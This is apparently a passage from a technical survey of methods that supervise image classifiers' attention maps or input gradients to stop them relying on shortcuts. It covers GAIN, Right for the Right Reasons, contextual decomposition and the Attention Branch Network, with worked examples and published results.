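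Removing every pixel above a fixed threshold would block training. A small change in a map value usually leaves the set of removed pixels as it was, so the gradient is zero. GAIN therefore uses a smooth version of the threshold, the soft mask $T$:

$$T(A^c) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\omega(A^c-\sigma))}, \qquad I^{*c} = I - T(A^c)\odot I .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the threshold, the scale $\omega$ sets how sharp it is, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the image pixel by pixel. The result $I^{*c}$ is the erased image.

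As an illustration, take an invented picture of a boat with four regions, a threshold of 0.5 and a scale of 10. (Li and colleagues do not report the settings they used.) The classifier relies mainly on the water:

| Region | Map value | Share erased | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.9 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Hull | 0.4 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Mast | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

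The water is gone from the erased image, but most of the boat remains. A larger scale makes the soft mask's cutoff sharper. At a scale of 100, the mask would erase less than 0.01% of the hull.

The attention mining loss is the average score that the erased images still get for their own classes, where $n$ is the number of classes in the label:

$$L_{am} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s^c(I^{*c}), \qquad L_{self} = L_{cl} + \alpha L_{am} .$$

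Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ throughout. If the hull and mast still produce a high score for "boat", the mining loss is high, and training can reduce it by extending the map over them. Raising the hull's map value from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, would erase 95% of the hull.

The slope of the soft mask, $\omega T(1-T)$, affects where the map grows. It is 1.97 for the hull, 0.18 for the water and the mast, and 0.07 for the sky. Other things being equal, the training gradient is therefore largest for regions near the threshold, and the map spreads outward from its existing edges.

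Unlike the earlier erasing methods, GAIN needs only one map from one network, and its users can drop the second pass once training ends.

### Cheap ways to reduce the mining loss

Li and colleagues intended the mining loss to make the map cover everything that supports the class. A map that covers the entire image reduces the loss just as well, because the erased image is then blank. Neither term of $L_{self}$ penalises a map for being too large.

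The conference version of *Tell Me Where to Look* adds the claim that optimising the two losses jointly prevents the network from erasing all pixels, but it is hard to see why it would. In the toy network, the CAMs (4, 0; 0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) have the same classification loss. Dividing the second map by its maximum makes it 1 everywhere, so it erases the whole image without increasing the classification loss. Li and colleagues report that they had no trouble with convergence and that the total loss fell by about 90% after one pass through the data and 98% after fifteen, but the loss would also fall if the map spread too far.

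Stammes, Runia and colleagues (2020), in *Find it if You Can*, point out that hiding the whole image is a trivial solution, and they add a penalty on the average value of the map. Even with this penalty, raising the weight of the mining loss from 0 to 0.1 reduced precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the object) from 58.3% to 52.7%. Recall (the share of the object's pixels that the map marks) rose from 58.2% to 69.3%. A weight of 0.05 gave the best compromise. *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention* (2018) similarly describes how an erasing method marks more background the longer it trains, which makes it difficult to decide when to stop.

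Because the two streams share their weights, the network can also reduce the loss without widening the map, by learning to give a low score to whatever remains in the erased image. It could stop responding to hulls, or learn that a blurry hole in a picture means that the class is absent. Stammes and colleagues used a separate second network, trained to recognise the object in the erased image. The first network then can't reduce the loss by making the second one worse at recognition, so it has to remove the evidence from the image. Their stated reason for the change, however, was that a single set of weights may suit neither intact nor erased images very well.

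### Adding masks and boxes

The extended version of GAIN adds a third stream for training images that have a mask $H^c$. Its loss is the squared difference between the map and the mask:

$$L_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c (A^c - H^c)^2, \qquad L_{ext} = L_{cl} + 1\cdot L_{am} + 10\cdot L_e .$$

In the invented picture, the mask is 1 on the hull and mast and 0 on the water and sky. The squared error of the original map, summed over the four regions, is 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.81 + 0 = 1.98. After the mining loss raises the map's value on the hull to 0.8, the error is 1.66, and the water still accounts for 0.81 of it. Minimizing the squared error therefore pushes down the map's value on the water.

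The two guidance losses may do more together than either does alone. Once the squared error has moved the attention map from the water to the boat, the erased image shows water with a hole where the boat was, and the mining loss trains the network to give this image a low score for "boat". This resembles adding pictures of water without boats to the training set, the remedy Choe and colleagues proposed for ducks. Li and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they did not test the extended version on boats without the mining loss.

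Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Attention Inference Network*, the journal version, add a loss for boxes, which take about a fifteenth of the time that masks take to draw. With $B^c$ equal to 1 inside the box and 0 outside, it is

$$L_{bbox} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \Big\{\big[(1-B^c)\odot A^c\big]^2 + \big[B^c\odot(A^c-S)\big]^2\Big\}.$$

The first term penalizes nonzero values in the map outside the box. The second penalizes differences inside the box between the map and a saliency map $S$, which a separate program produces by detecting conspicuous objects. Without the second term, a map of all zeros would have no box loss.

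### Segmentation on PASCAL VOC

Li and colleagues first tested the maps as a starting point for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They trained on 10,582 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes plus background. They kept the pixels above 20% of each map's maximum as a rough outline of the object and passed these outlines to SEC, an earlier segmentation method by Kolesnikov and Lampert, which trained a second network on them. The score is the mean IoU over the classes (mIoU), in per cent.

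| Source of the outlines | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| SEC baseline, labels only | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| GAIN, labels only | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Extended GAIN, 200 masks | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Extended GAIN, 1,464 masks | 60.5 | 62.1 |

The first 200 masks added 3.0 points on the validation set, and the next 1,264 added only 2.2. In the journal version, training with boxes instead of masks scored 56.8 with 200 boxes and 58.0 with 1,464. If drawing a box takes a fifteenth as long as drawing a mask, 1,464 boxes take as long as about 98 masks, and they did almost as well as 200 masks.

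Some of self-guidance's 4.6-point improvement over the SEC baseline may come from the saliency detector that Li and colleagues used to find background regions. Stammes and colleagues therefore class GAIN with the methods that use saliency masks, while they list SEC as using only image labels. The 2017 erasing method of Wei and colleagues had already reached 55.0, but it needs repeated rounds, so self-guidance improved convenience more than accuracy. The increase from 55.3 to 60.5 is better evidence of the effect of mask supervision, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

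Later methods have surpassed these 2018 figures. In 2019, Li and colleagues reached 59.4 without masks and 64.1 with 1,464 masks by replacing SEC with a newer segmentation network. In 2020, Stammes and colleagues listed a method that reached 66.3 from labels alone and one that reached 84.6 by training on masks for all the images.

Good segmentation gives no information about whether the classifier has stopped using the water.

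### Boats without water, and water without boats

To test whether the networks detected boats or only water, Li and colleagues collected 100 pictures from the Internet, 50 of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. A classifier that detected only water would get all of them wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. They tested the same networks that had supplied the maps for segmentation. The extended networks had trained on 200, 400 or 1,464 masks across all classes, which included 9, 23 or 78 pictures with boats, respectively.

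| Test images | No guidance | Self-guidance | 9 boat masks | 23 boat masks | 78 boat masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC validation set | 83% | 90% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 76% | 84% |
| Both kinds together | 36% | 55% | 66% | 75% | 84% |

The baseline network classified 70% of the pictures that showed only water as containing a boat. This error was hard to detect from its 83% score on the ordinary validation images, because nearly all the boats in those images are on water.

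Self-guidance more than doubled the accuracy on pictures of water without boats, but raised it by only 6 percentage points, or three pictures, on boats without water. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of the attention map. The self-guided network uses the boat as well as the water, so water alone less often leads it to report a boat. But it still relies partly on water, which makes boats without water harder for it to recognize.

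Self-guidance could not separate the boat from the water because neither of its losses distinguishes between them. The classification loss rewards any evidence that predicts the label, and water predicts "boat" very well. As long as the network responds to water, the mining loss is lower when the map includes it. If the map value of the water fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the water would reappear in the erased image, and the network would give that image a high boat score.

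The shared weights may also have limited accuracy on boats without water. When the map lies mainly on the water, the erased image is roughly a boat without water, and the mining loss trains the network to give that image a low score for "boat", which would be the wrong answer in the test. Li and colleagues did not examine this, but it would be consistent with the gain of only three pictures.

Masks supply the missing information, and with 78 masked pictures of boats, accuracy reached 84% on both halves of the test. The equal gains point to a real change in the evidence the network uses, because a network that only answered "boat" less often would have improved on the water pictures and got worse on the boats. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With 50 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 92% for a score of 84%, and about 29% to 56% for a score of 42%. The self-guided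 network's gain from 42% to 48%, however, could easily be due to chance.

The result is still based on 100 pictures that the method's inventors chose themselves, and they report only one accuracy per condition, with no spread over repeated training runs. The labels "9", "23" and "78" also understate the work, because they count only masks for pictures with boats. The last network had 1,386 further masks for pictures without boats, which may also have helped, for instance by showing which pixels belong to birds or people near water.

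The boat experiment is still better evidence than any of the attention maps because it tests the classifier's predictions. Training with the guidance loss directly optimizes the map, so a map that covers the boat is expected.

Segmentation scores and accuracy on boats without water moved in opposite directions when masks were added. In the journal version, the IoU for boats on the validation set rose from 27.6 with the SEC baseline to 49.1 with self-guidance, but the self-guided network correctly classified only 48% of boats without water. With 200 masks, that accuracy rose to 64%, while the IoU fell to 44.3. The segmentation scores measure the attention map only indirectly, because a second network and a saliency detector help produce the outlines and may have removed much of the water from them. Even so, choosing the classifier with the better boat segmentation score would have meant choosing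 the one that depended more on water.

Kolesnikov and Lampert's own remedy improved the maps without retraining the network, so its classifications did not change. They grouped the features of the regions that the trained network had marked, and had a person label each group as object or distraction, which took less than six hours for 1,000 classes. They then deleted the distracting regions from the maps, which raised the share of speedboats with a correct box from 42% to 80%.

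### Industrial parts on new backgrounds

A second experiment used photographs of an industrial camera in one of two orientations. The camera is almost symmetrical, and only some gaps and small markers on its surface distinguish the two orientations. Li and colleagues trained the network on 700 pictures and drew boxes around the distinguishing areas in 40 of them. They tested it on 100 pictures taken like the training pictures and on 100 with a different viewpoint and background.

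The unguided network correctly classified nearly all the familiar pictures but only about 50% of the new ones, the rate expected from guessing. The guided network classified every picture in both sets correctly.

Here the boxes marked only the decisive details. With a box around the entire camera, the network could still have used any accidental feature of the camera's appearance, comparable to the faces in the doctor-and-nurse pictures. Drawing the smaller boxes requires knowing in advance which features the classifier should use. That is easy with markers on a camera, but much harder with, say, the difference between two diseases on an X-ray.

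The journal version describes the guided network as having only the classification stream and the stream with the extra annotation. If so, the mining loss did not contribute to the improvement, and the camera experiment is the cleaner test of attention supervision with annotated regions. The experiment is also very small, and the researchers themselves call it a toy experiment. All the pictures show one device, and the researchers chose how the new pictures differ from the old.

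For the journal version, Li and colleagues added a larger test with an industrial workpiece in four orientations. They trained on 6,118 pictures taken in an office and tested on 2,059 taken inside the machine where the classifier was to work. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. They used a DenseNet instead of the VGG used in the other experiments.

| Annotation | Accuracy inside the machine |
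|---|---|
| Labels only | 42.3% |
| Labels and 60 boxes | 59.0% |
| Labels and 120 boxes | 73.0% |

Random variation cannot explain differences this large on 2,059 pictures, although pictures of one part in one machine are probably very alike. This is the most persuasive of the three tests because the shift in background arose in the factory rather than being constructed by the researchers. The test lacks a useful comparison with a network given 120 labelled pictures from the machine itself. Those pictures might have helped as much as the boxes and taken less work.

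Li and colleagues note that training with boxes moved the network's attention to the workpiece whether or not the prediction was right. An attention map on the correct object therefore did not indicate a correct answer. In their four example pictures, the network trained with 60 boxes answered 90 degrees for workpieces at 180 and 270 degrees.

### Bottle defects and newer networks

Later work has applied the idea to other networks, with less encouraging results for the classifier. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks to separate intact glass bottles from broken or contaminated ones. They trained the networks with and without guidance, five times each. Their data came from the inspection benchmark MVTec-AD and consisted of 209 intact bottles for training and 63 defective ones with masks.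 In a second condition, they added 60 artificial pictures of defective bottles without masks.

Their guidance loss acts on a simpler map than GAIN's. They average all the feature maps of the last convolutional layer with equal weight, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and compare it with the mask. For intact bottles, a further penalty keeps the map's values low. Averaging the maps equally avoids Grad-CAM's extra backward pass but leaves out the class weights. In the toy network, the average of the two feature maps is (2, 0; 0, 2) whatever the class weights are, so the map cannot show which feature the score depends on.

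They scored the maps by pixel-AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is chance. To see whether the effect carried over to another kind of map, they also computed Grad-CAM. These are the averages for the condition with real pictures only:

| Network | Trained map, without guidance | Trained map, with guidance | Grad-CAM, without guidance | Grad-CAM, with guidance |
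|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (2016) | 0.464 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.579 |
| MobileNetV2 (2018) | 0.563 | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| EfficientNetB0 (2019) | 0.552 | 0.582 | 0.749 | 0.753 |
| ConvNeXt-T (2022) | 0.680 | 0.645 | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The map used in the loss improved on three networks but remained not far above chance. The highest score among those three after guidance was 0.627, for EfficientNetB0 with the artificial pictures. Grad-CAM improved significantly only on ResNet50, which classified poorly in this experiment and found fewer than half of the defective bottles. For the other networks, training changed the map used in the loss but had little effect on Grad-CAM.

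On ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the four, guidance had no reliable effect on either map. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suspect that the layer they used is the cause. The last convolution in ConvNeXt-T processes each feature map separately, and the average over all of them may be too flat to give training a useful direction. They did not measure the gradients to check this. If they are right, a guidance loss that works on one network can fail on another because of a detail of the network's design, and the signal has to be chosen separately for each network.

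Classification did not change significantly on any network. This is consistent with the boat and camera experiments, because the test bottles came from the same source as the training bottles, so ignoring a shortcut brings no gain. ConvNeXt-T's ranking could not improve because it already placed all defective bottles above all intact ones without guidance.

The statistical evidence for the better maps is also modest. Four of eight comparisons reached the usual 5% level, but Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Under the simplest correction, dividing 5% by eight, only EfficientNetB0 with the artificial pictures would pass. The researchers had only about 9 to 12 real defective bottles per training run for measuring the maps. They also used the same held-out pictures to decide when to stop training, although they based that decision on the classification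 loss, not the maps.

PatchCore is a better option for someone who mainly wants to find the defects. It stores features of intact bottles and flags whatever differs from them, and it scored 0.983 on the same benchmark without training on any masks.

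## Right for the Right Reasons: penalising evidence outside the relevant region

GAIN's masks mark what a classifier should use, but it is often easier to mark what it should ignore. A dermatologist may struggle to outline the exact pixels that show a mole is malignant, but can see at once that a coloured patch stuck next to the mole is irrelevant. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) designed a loss for such annotations. The loss uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels to penalise the network when small changes to irrelevant pixels would change that output. Later work tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions and images of diseased leaves.

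### Squaring the irrelevant gradients

Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if an annotator marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for that image, with $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}} .$$

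The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. The middle term penalises the squared gradient at every marked pixel. Images without annotations add nothing to this term, so annotators need not mark every image in the collection.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. In many networks, they should be small when the answer is clear.

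"Right for the Right Reasons" penalises the input gradients of the summed log probabilities because this worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. Let $s$ be the difference between the two class scores and $p$ the probability of the first class. The slope of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.02 at $p = 0.98$, so a penalty on the gradient of $p$ would nearly vanish for confident answers. The slope of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $1-2p$, or −0.96 there. However, this slope is zero at $p = 0.5$, so an image on which the network is undecided receives no penalty, however much the irrelevant pixels affect $s$.

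Training on this loss requires second derivatives. Take a network with one weight, $f = wx$, where $x$ is an irrelevant pixel. If the penalty acts directly on $f$, the pixel gradient is $w$, the penalty is $\lambda_1 w^2$, and each training step pushes $w$ towards zero. For a larger network, the derivative of the penalty with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\lambda_1\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^2 = 2\lambda_1\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial x},$$

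and the last factor differentiates the output twice, once by the pixel and once by the weight. The program therefore needs a second backward pass, as it does when training on a Grad-CAM map. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, measured the cost on a small convolutional network. One pass through the training data took 11.2 seconds instead of 4.7, and peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes.

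Choosing $\lambda_1$ is difficult because the usual method, comparing accuracy on held-out images, favours networks that use the shortcut if those images also contain it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are similar in size, which meant a value of about 1,000 in most of their experiments. An error of a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger value made the classification loss negligible and reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

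### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4×4-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade is $255-25y$ for the digit $y$, from 255 for a 0 to 30 for a 9, so the shade alone is enough to identify the digit. In the test pictures, the shade is random.

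On ordinary MNIST, the network classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, it got 99.6% right in training but only 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the penalty restored test accuracy to about 96%.

The network was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, not a convolutional network. Each unit in the first hidden layer had its own weight for every pixel, so the network could ignore the squares completely by setting the weights from the 64 corner pixels to zero. This would lose almost no useful information, because MNIST digits seldom reach the corners. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so later layers have to discard whatever the filters detect in the corners.

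Rieger and colleagues found that the penalty also works on a small convolutional network, where it raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, averaged over thirty runs. But the problem was still easy, because the network's last layers had separate weights for each location and the squares appeared in only four places.

Editing the pictures can work as well as the gradient penalty. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, ran a similar test with pictures of clothes. Accuracy was 48% without correction and 85% with the penalty. Adding one copy of each training picture with random values in the square gave 82%, and adding three copies gave 85%. The penalty is more useful where a marked region has no obvious replacement.

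### Finding several classifiers without annotation

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows which pixels are irrelevant. It trains a network normally and then marks, in every training image, the pixels whose gradient is at least a set fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one. It trains another network with a penalty on the gradients at those pixels, adds that network's most important pixels to the mask, and repeats until accuracy drops or the important pixels stop changing. An expert then chooses among the classifiers.

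"Right for the Right Reasons" tested the penalty on artificial 5×5 images in which two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. A second network, penalised for using the corners, used the top row instead. A third, penalised for using either region, did no better than guessing because no rule remained.

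On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached the ordinary test accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares. By the last round, however, some networks had begun to use the squares again. The method resembles adversarial erasing and has a similar weakness, which is that a later classifier isn't necessarily better. Someone must recognise the good one, which takes either knowledge of the subject or test images without the shortcut.

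### Colour patches beside skin lesions

Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, a method that calculates how much a chosen group of pixels contributes to a class score. At each layer it splits the values into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. At the end, the two parts add up to the score. Their loss penalises the difference between $\beta$ and a target $t$, which is zero for irrelevant pixels:

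$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\rVert_1 ,$$

where $S$ runs over the marked groups of pixels in image $i$.

The decomposition runs forward through the network along with the prediction, so training needs only first derivatives. One can also freeze the early layers and train just the last few, without calculating gradients for the frozen part. Without freezing, the method used more time and memory on Decoy MNIST than Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, taking 17.1 seconds per pass and 0.068 gigabytes.

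The main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images contained colourful patches, and none of the malignant ones did. A program identified the patches as segments whose colour differed clearly from typical Caucasian skin. Rieger and colleagues then trained the last layers of a VGG-16 network to separate benign from malignant lesions.

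In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All values are averages of three runs.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
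| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The decomposition penalty scored best in every column, but only by a small margin. Leaving the patched images out of training achieved at least half of its F1 gain. The test also did not include the dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, because the collection had no such images. A network that classified every patched image as benign would have made no mistakes on the patched images. Pasting patches into malignant images would have tested for this directly.

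Rieger and colleagues conclude from the third row that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. This conclusion seems too strong. Memory limits forced them to use a batch size of 16 and a very low learning rate for the gradient penalty, and they could not search widely for better settings. These restrictions may explain the low scores.

Nobody had marked the rulers that appear in some images, and the networks trained with and without the penalty both used them as a shortcut. Doctors often photograph a ruler next to a lesion they consider cancerous. In a rough count, rulers or similar measures appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. If a mask marks only known distractions, the network can still use any others. A mask of everything outside the lesion would have included the rulers.

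Some shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the object, so no mask can separate them. In a coloured version of MNIST, for example, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. Accuracy was 0.2% both with ordinary training and with the gradient penalty, compared with 10% for guessing. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and reached 31.0%. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes a similar limit for programs that grade spoken English, where gradient penalties and related methods require the shortcut to be an explicit input.

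### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues studied a shortcut that arose in a laboratory. Their 2,410 images showed small discs of sugar-beet leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. Of these images, 504 were of healthy controls and 1,906 came from plants infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. The researchers photographed each disc on five successive days and put all its pictures in either the training set or the test set, so that the network couldn't do better by recognising individual discs.

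One convolutional network used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light from 380 to 1,010 nanometres. It reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. This looked too high, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected samples the network relied on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently under infected leaves than under healthy ones.

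A plant expert judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network. They changed Ross and colleagues' loss to penalise gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They chose $\lambda_1$ by inspecting the resulting maps and picking a value that made them look plausible, so the maps cannot also serve as evidence that the network had changed.

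They had no leaves photographed without agar, so they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform filling. These are the balanced accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
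| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

With the second filling, the ordinary network fell to chance, while the corrected network still reached 82%. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network used. The loss of four points on the original images is also consistent with this, because the agar was informative there.

The correction was probably incomplete. A network that ignored the background entirely would score the same whatever filled it, but the corrected network scored 95%, 87% and 82%. This may be because a last-layer cell above the leaf also draws on pixels outside the leaf, so some information about the agar can reach it without being penalised. The artificial edge around the leaf may also have lowered the scores.

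With ordinary colour images, the researchers tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000 but never got the network to ignore the background fully. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour photographs do not record. A penalty can make a network use better evidence only if the images contain enough of that evidence.

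Schramowski and colleagues also asked 106 people to judge a simulated classifier as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose with accuracy when the explanations converged on the correct rule or when there were no explanations. It did not rise significantly when the explanations converged on a wrong rule. People evidently use explanations to judge a classifier, so a penalty that improved the maps but left the shortcut in place could lead them to trust a classifier they shouldn't.

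### What a small gradient leaves open

A gradient describes only tiny changes, so a classifier can depend on a feature whose gradient is zero, as with the score $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 3$. The penalty would then be zero as well. Decoy MNIST gives a neat example, because the training squares come in only ten shades: 30, 55, 80 and so on up to 255. Consider a network that calculates this function of the shade $s$:

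$$h(s) = s - \frac{25}{2\pi}\sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{25}\Big).$$

The curve is shaped like a staircase, flat and equal to $s$ at each of the ten shades and rising between them. A network that used $h$ could identify every training digit from the square without incurring any penalty.

Ross and colleagues' network evidently didn't learn such a staircase, or its test accuracy would have stayed low. Its small size and the penalty on large weights both favour smoother functions. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues argue that gradient penalties depend on this smoothing. They trained a small network on points with two features and penalised its gradient along the irrelevant one. Without a weight penalty, the boundary between the classes didn't depend on the irrelevant feature near each training point but still curved with it overall. A strong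 weight penalty straightened it.

They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a mathematical model of random smooth functions. Even if the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the prediction still shifts with that feature. Their lower bound on the shift becomes small only when the functions are very smooth. In a neural network, a weight penalty smooths the response to relevant features too, which can reduce accuracy.

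Shrinking the network's scores can also shrink its gradients. Suppose two class scores differ by 4, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98. Dividing all scores by ten leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but the probability falls to 0.60 and the right-reasons term falls by a factor of about 2,400. The classification loss rises from 0.02 to 0.51, which discourages such a large reduction in scores but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Heo and colleagues found that penalising scores without normalising them smooths the whole model, since lowering every gradient also lowers the irrelevant ones.

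Normalising the map prevents the network's class weights from being scaled down just to reduce the penalty. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes a version of the loss that squares the marked part of a normalised Grad-CAM map. In the toy network from the start, where the bottom right cell holds water, dividing both class weights by ten changes the CAM from (4, 0; 0, 2) to (0.4, 0; 0, 0.2). Without normalisation, the squared penalty on the water falls from 4 to 0.04. If each map is first divided by its maximum, both become (1, 0; 0, 0.5), and the penalty stays at 0.25. However, training can still lower the penalty by strengthening the top left cell. The map (40, 0; 0, 2) has a normalised water value of only 0.05, although water adds as much to the score as before. Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of staircases, because Grad-CAM gets its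 weights from local gradients.

Decomposition helps with large changes because it measures a contribution instead of a slope. Take the score $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 3$ again. A decomposition that credits each feature with the score it would produce alone gives $x$ the full score of 1, so the penalty applies. But the result depends on the rule for splitting credit. If the score is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and both features equal 3, the same rule gives each feature the full score of 1, although removing either one alone would change nothing. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on such choices. Decomposition doesn't prevent rescaling either, since the contributions shrink along with the scores.

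*Right for Better Reasons* proposes a loss based on influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a training image changed. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* writes this loss with the influence multiplied by the input gradient, so the penalty is still zero wherever the input gradient is zero.

### Training on larger changes

Heo and colleagues' remedy is to change the irrelevant pixels during training and still require the correct label. The changes can be random noise or the most harmful changes a search can find. A third version calculates a guaranteed bound on the effect of all changes up to a given size, but it works well only for networks of fewer than about four layers. All three versions directly test whether the network depends on the irrelevant pixels, without using an explanation method. Ross and colleagues had avoided this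 approach because someone has to decide which changes make sense for the subject.

Training with random changes also gets harder as the irrelevant region grows. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that each give the answer exactly and one relevant feature that gives it with noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes, the relevant feature has a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but 0.01 for a thousand, and the background of a photograph has many thousands of pixels. They therefore recommend combining this training with the gradient penalty, and report that the combination made 20% to 90% fewer errors than the best earlier method.

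Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, went back to the gradient but penalised its largest value in a neighbourhood of the image. With $m$ marking the irrelevant pixels, their penalty is

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\ \big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert .$$

On the staircase above, a search that reaches halfway to the next shade finds a slope of 2 instead of 0. If the irrelevant gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the irrelevant pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. Finding the gradient's exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it with random samples or a gradient-based search, which can both miss a steep spot, or with a calculated upper bound.

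They compared these versions with earlier methods that learn from marked regions, using Decoy MNIST, an artificial medical dataset and three real-world benchmarks. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best previous methods, and an average accuracy gain of 6 percentage points. Annotating 20% of the training examples was enough to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and the quality of the annotations mattered more than their number. The method's inventors produced these results themselves, though Wicker and Piratla had also worked on the perturbation method that the new one surpassed.

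## The Attention Branch Network and human importance maps

The losses described so far act on maps or gradients computed from the classifier. An attention gate is part of the network, so changing it can change the classifier's prediction. In *Attention Branch Network*, Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a gate with class labels alone. Other researchers then trained gates with human importance maps, which show the regions to emphasise.

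### One feature extractor, two branches

Fukui and colleagues build an Attention Branch Network (ABN) by splitting an ordinary classifier, such as a ResNet, at one of its later layers. The first part, the feature extractor, turns the image $x$ into feature maps $g_c(x)$, where $c$ indexes the maps. Two branches receive these maps.

The attention branch also classifies the image. It produces one map for each class and averages each map into a class score, much like a network built for CAM. An extra filter combines the class maps into a single grid, and a sigmoid function squeezes each value in the grid to between 0 and 1, which gives the gate $M(x)$.

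The perception branch, which is the rest of the original classifier, receives the gated features $g'_c$ and gives the final answer. Fukui and colleagues tried two ways of applying the gate:

$$g'_c(x) = M(x)\cdot g_c(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad g'_c(x) = (1+M(x))\cdot g_c(x).$$

The training objective is the sum of two ordinary classification losses, one for each branch:

$$L = L_{att} + L_{per}.$$

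Neither loss uses a spatial annotation, so nothing directly rewards the gate for lying on the object.

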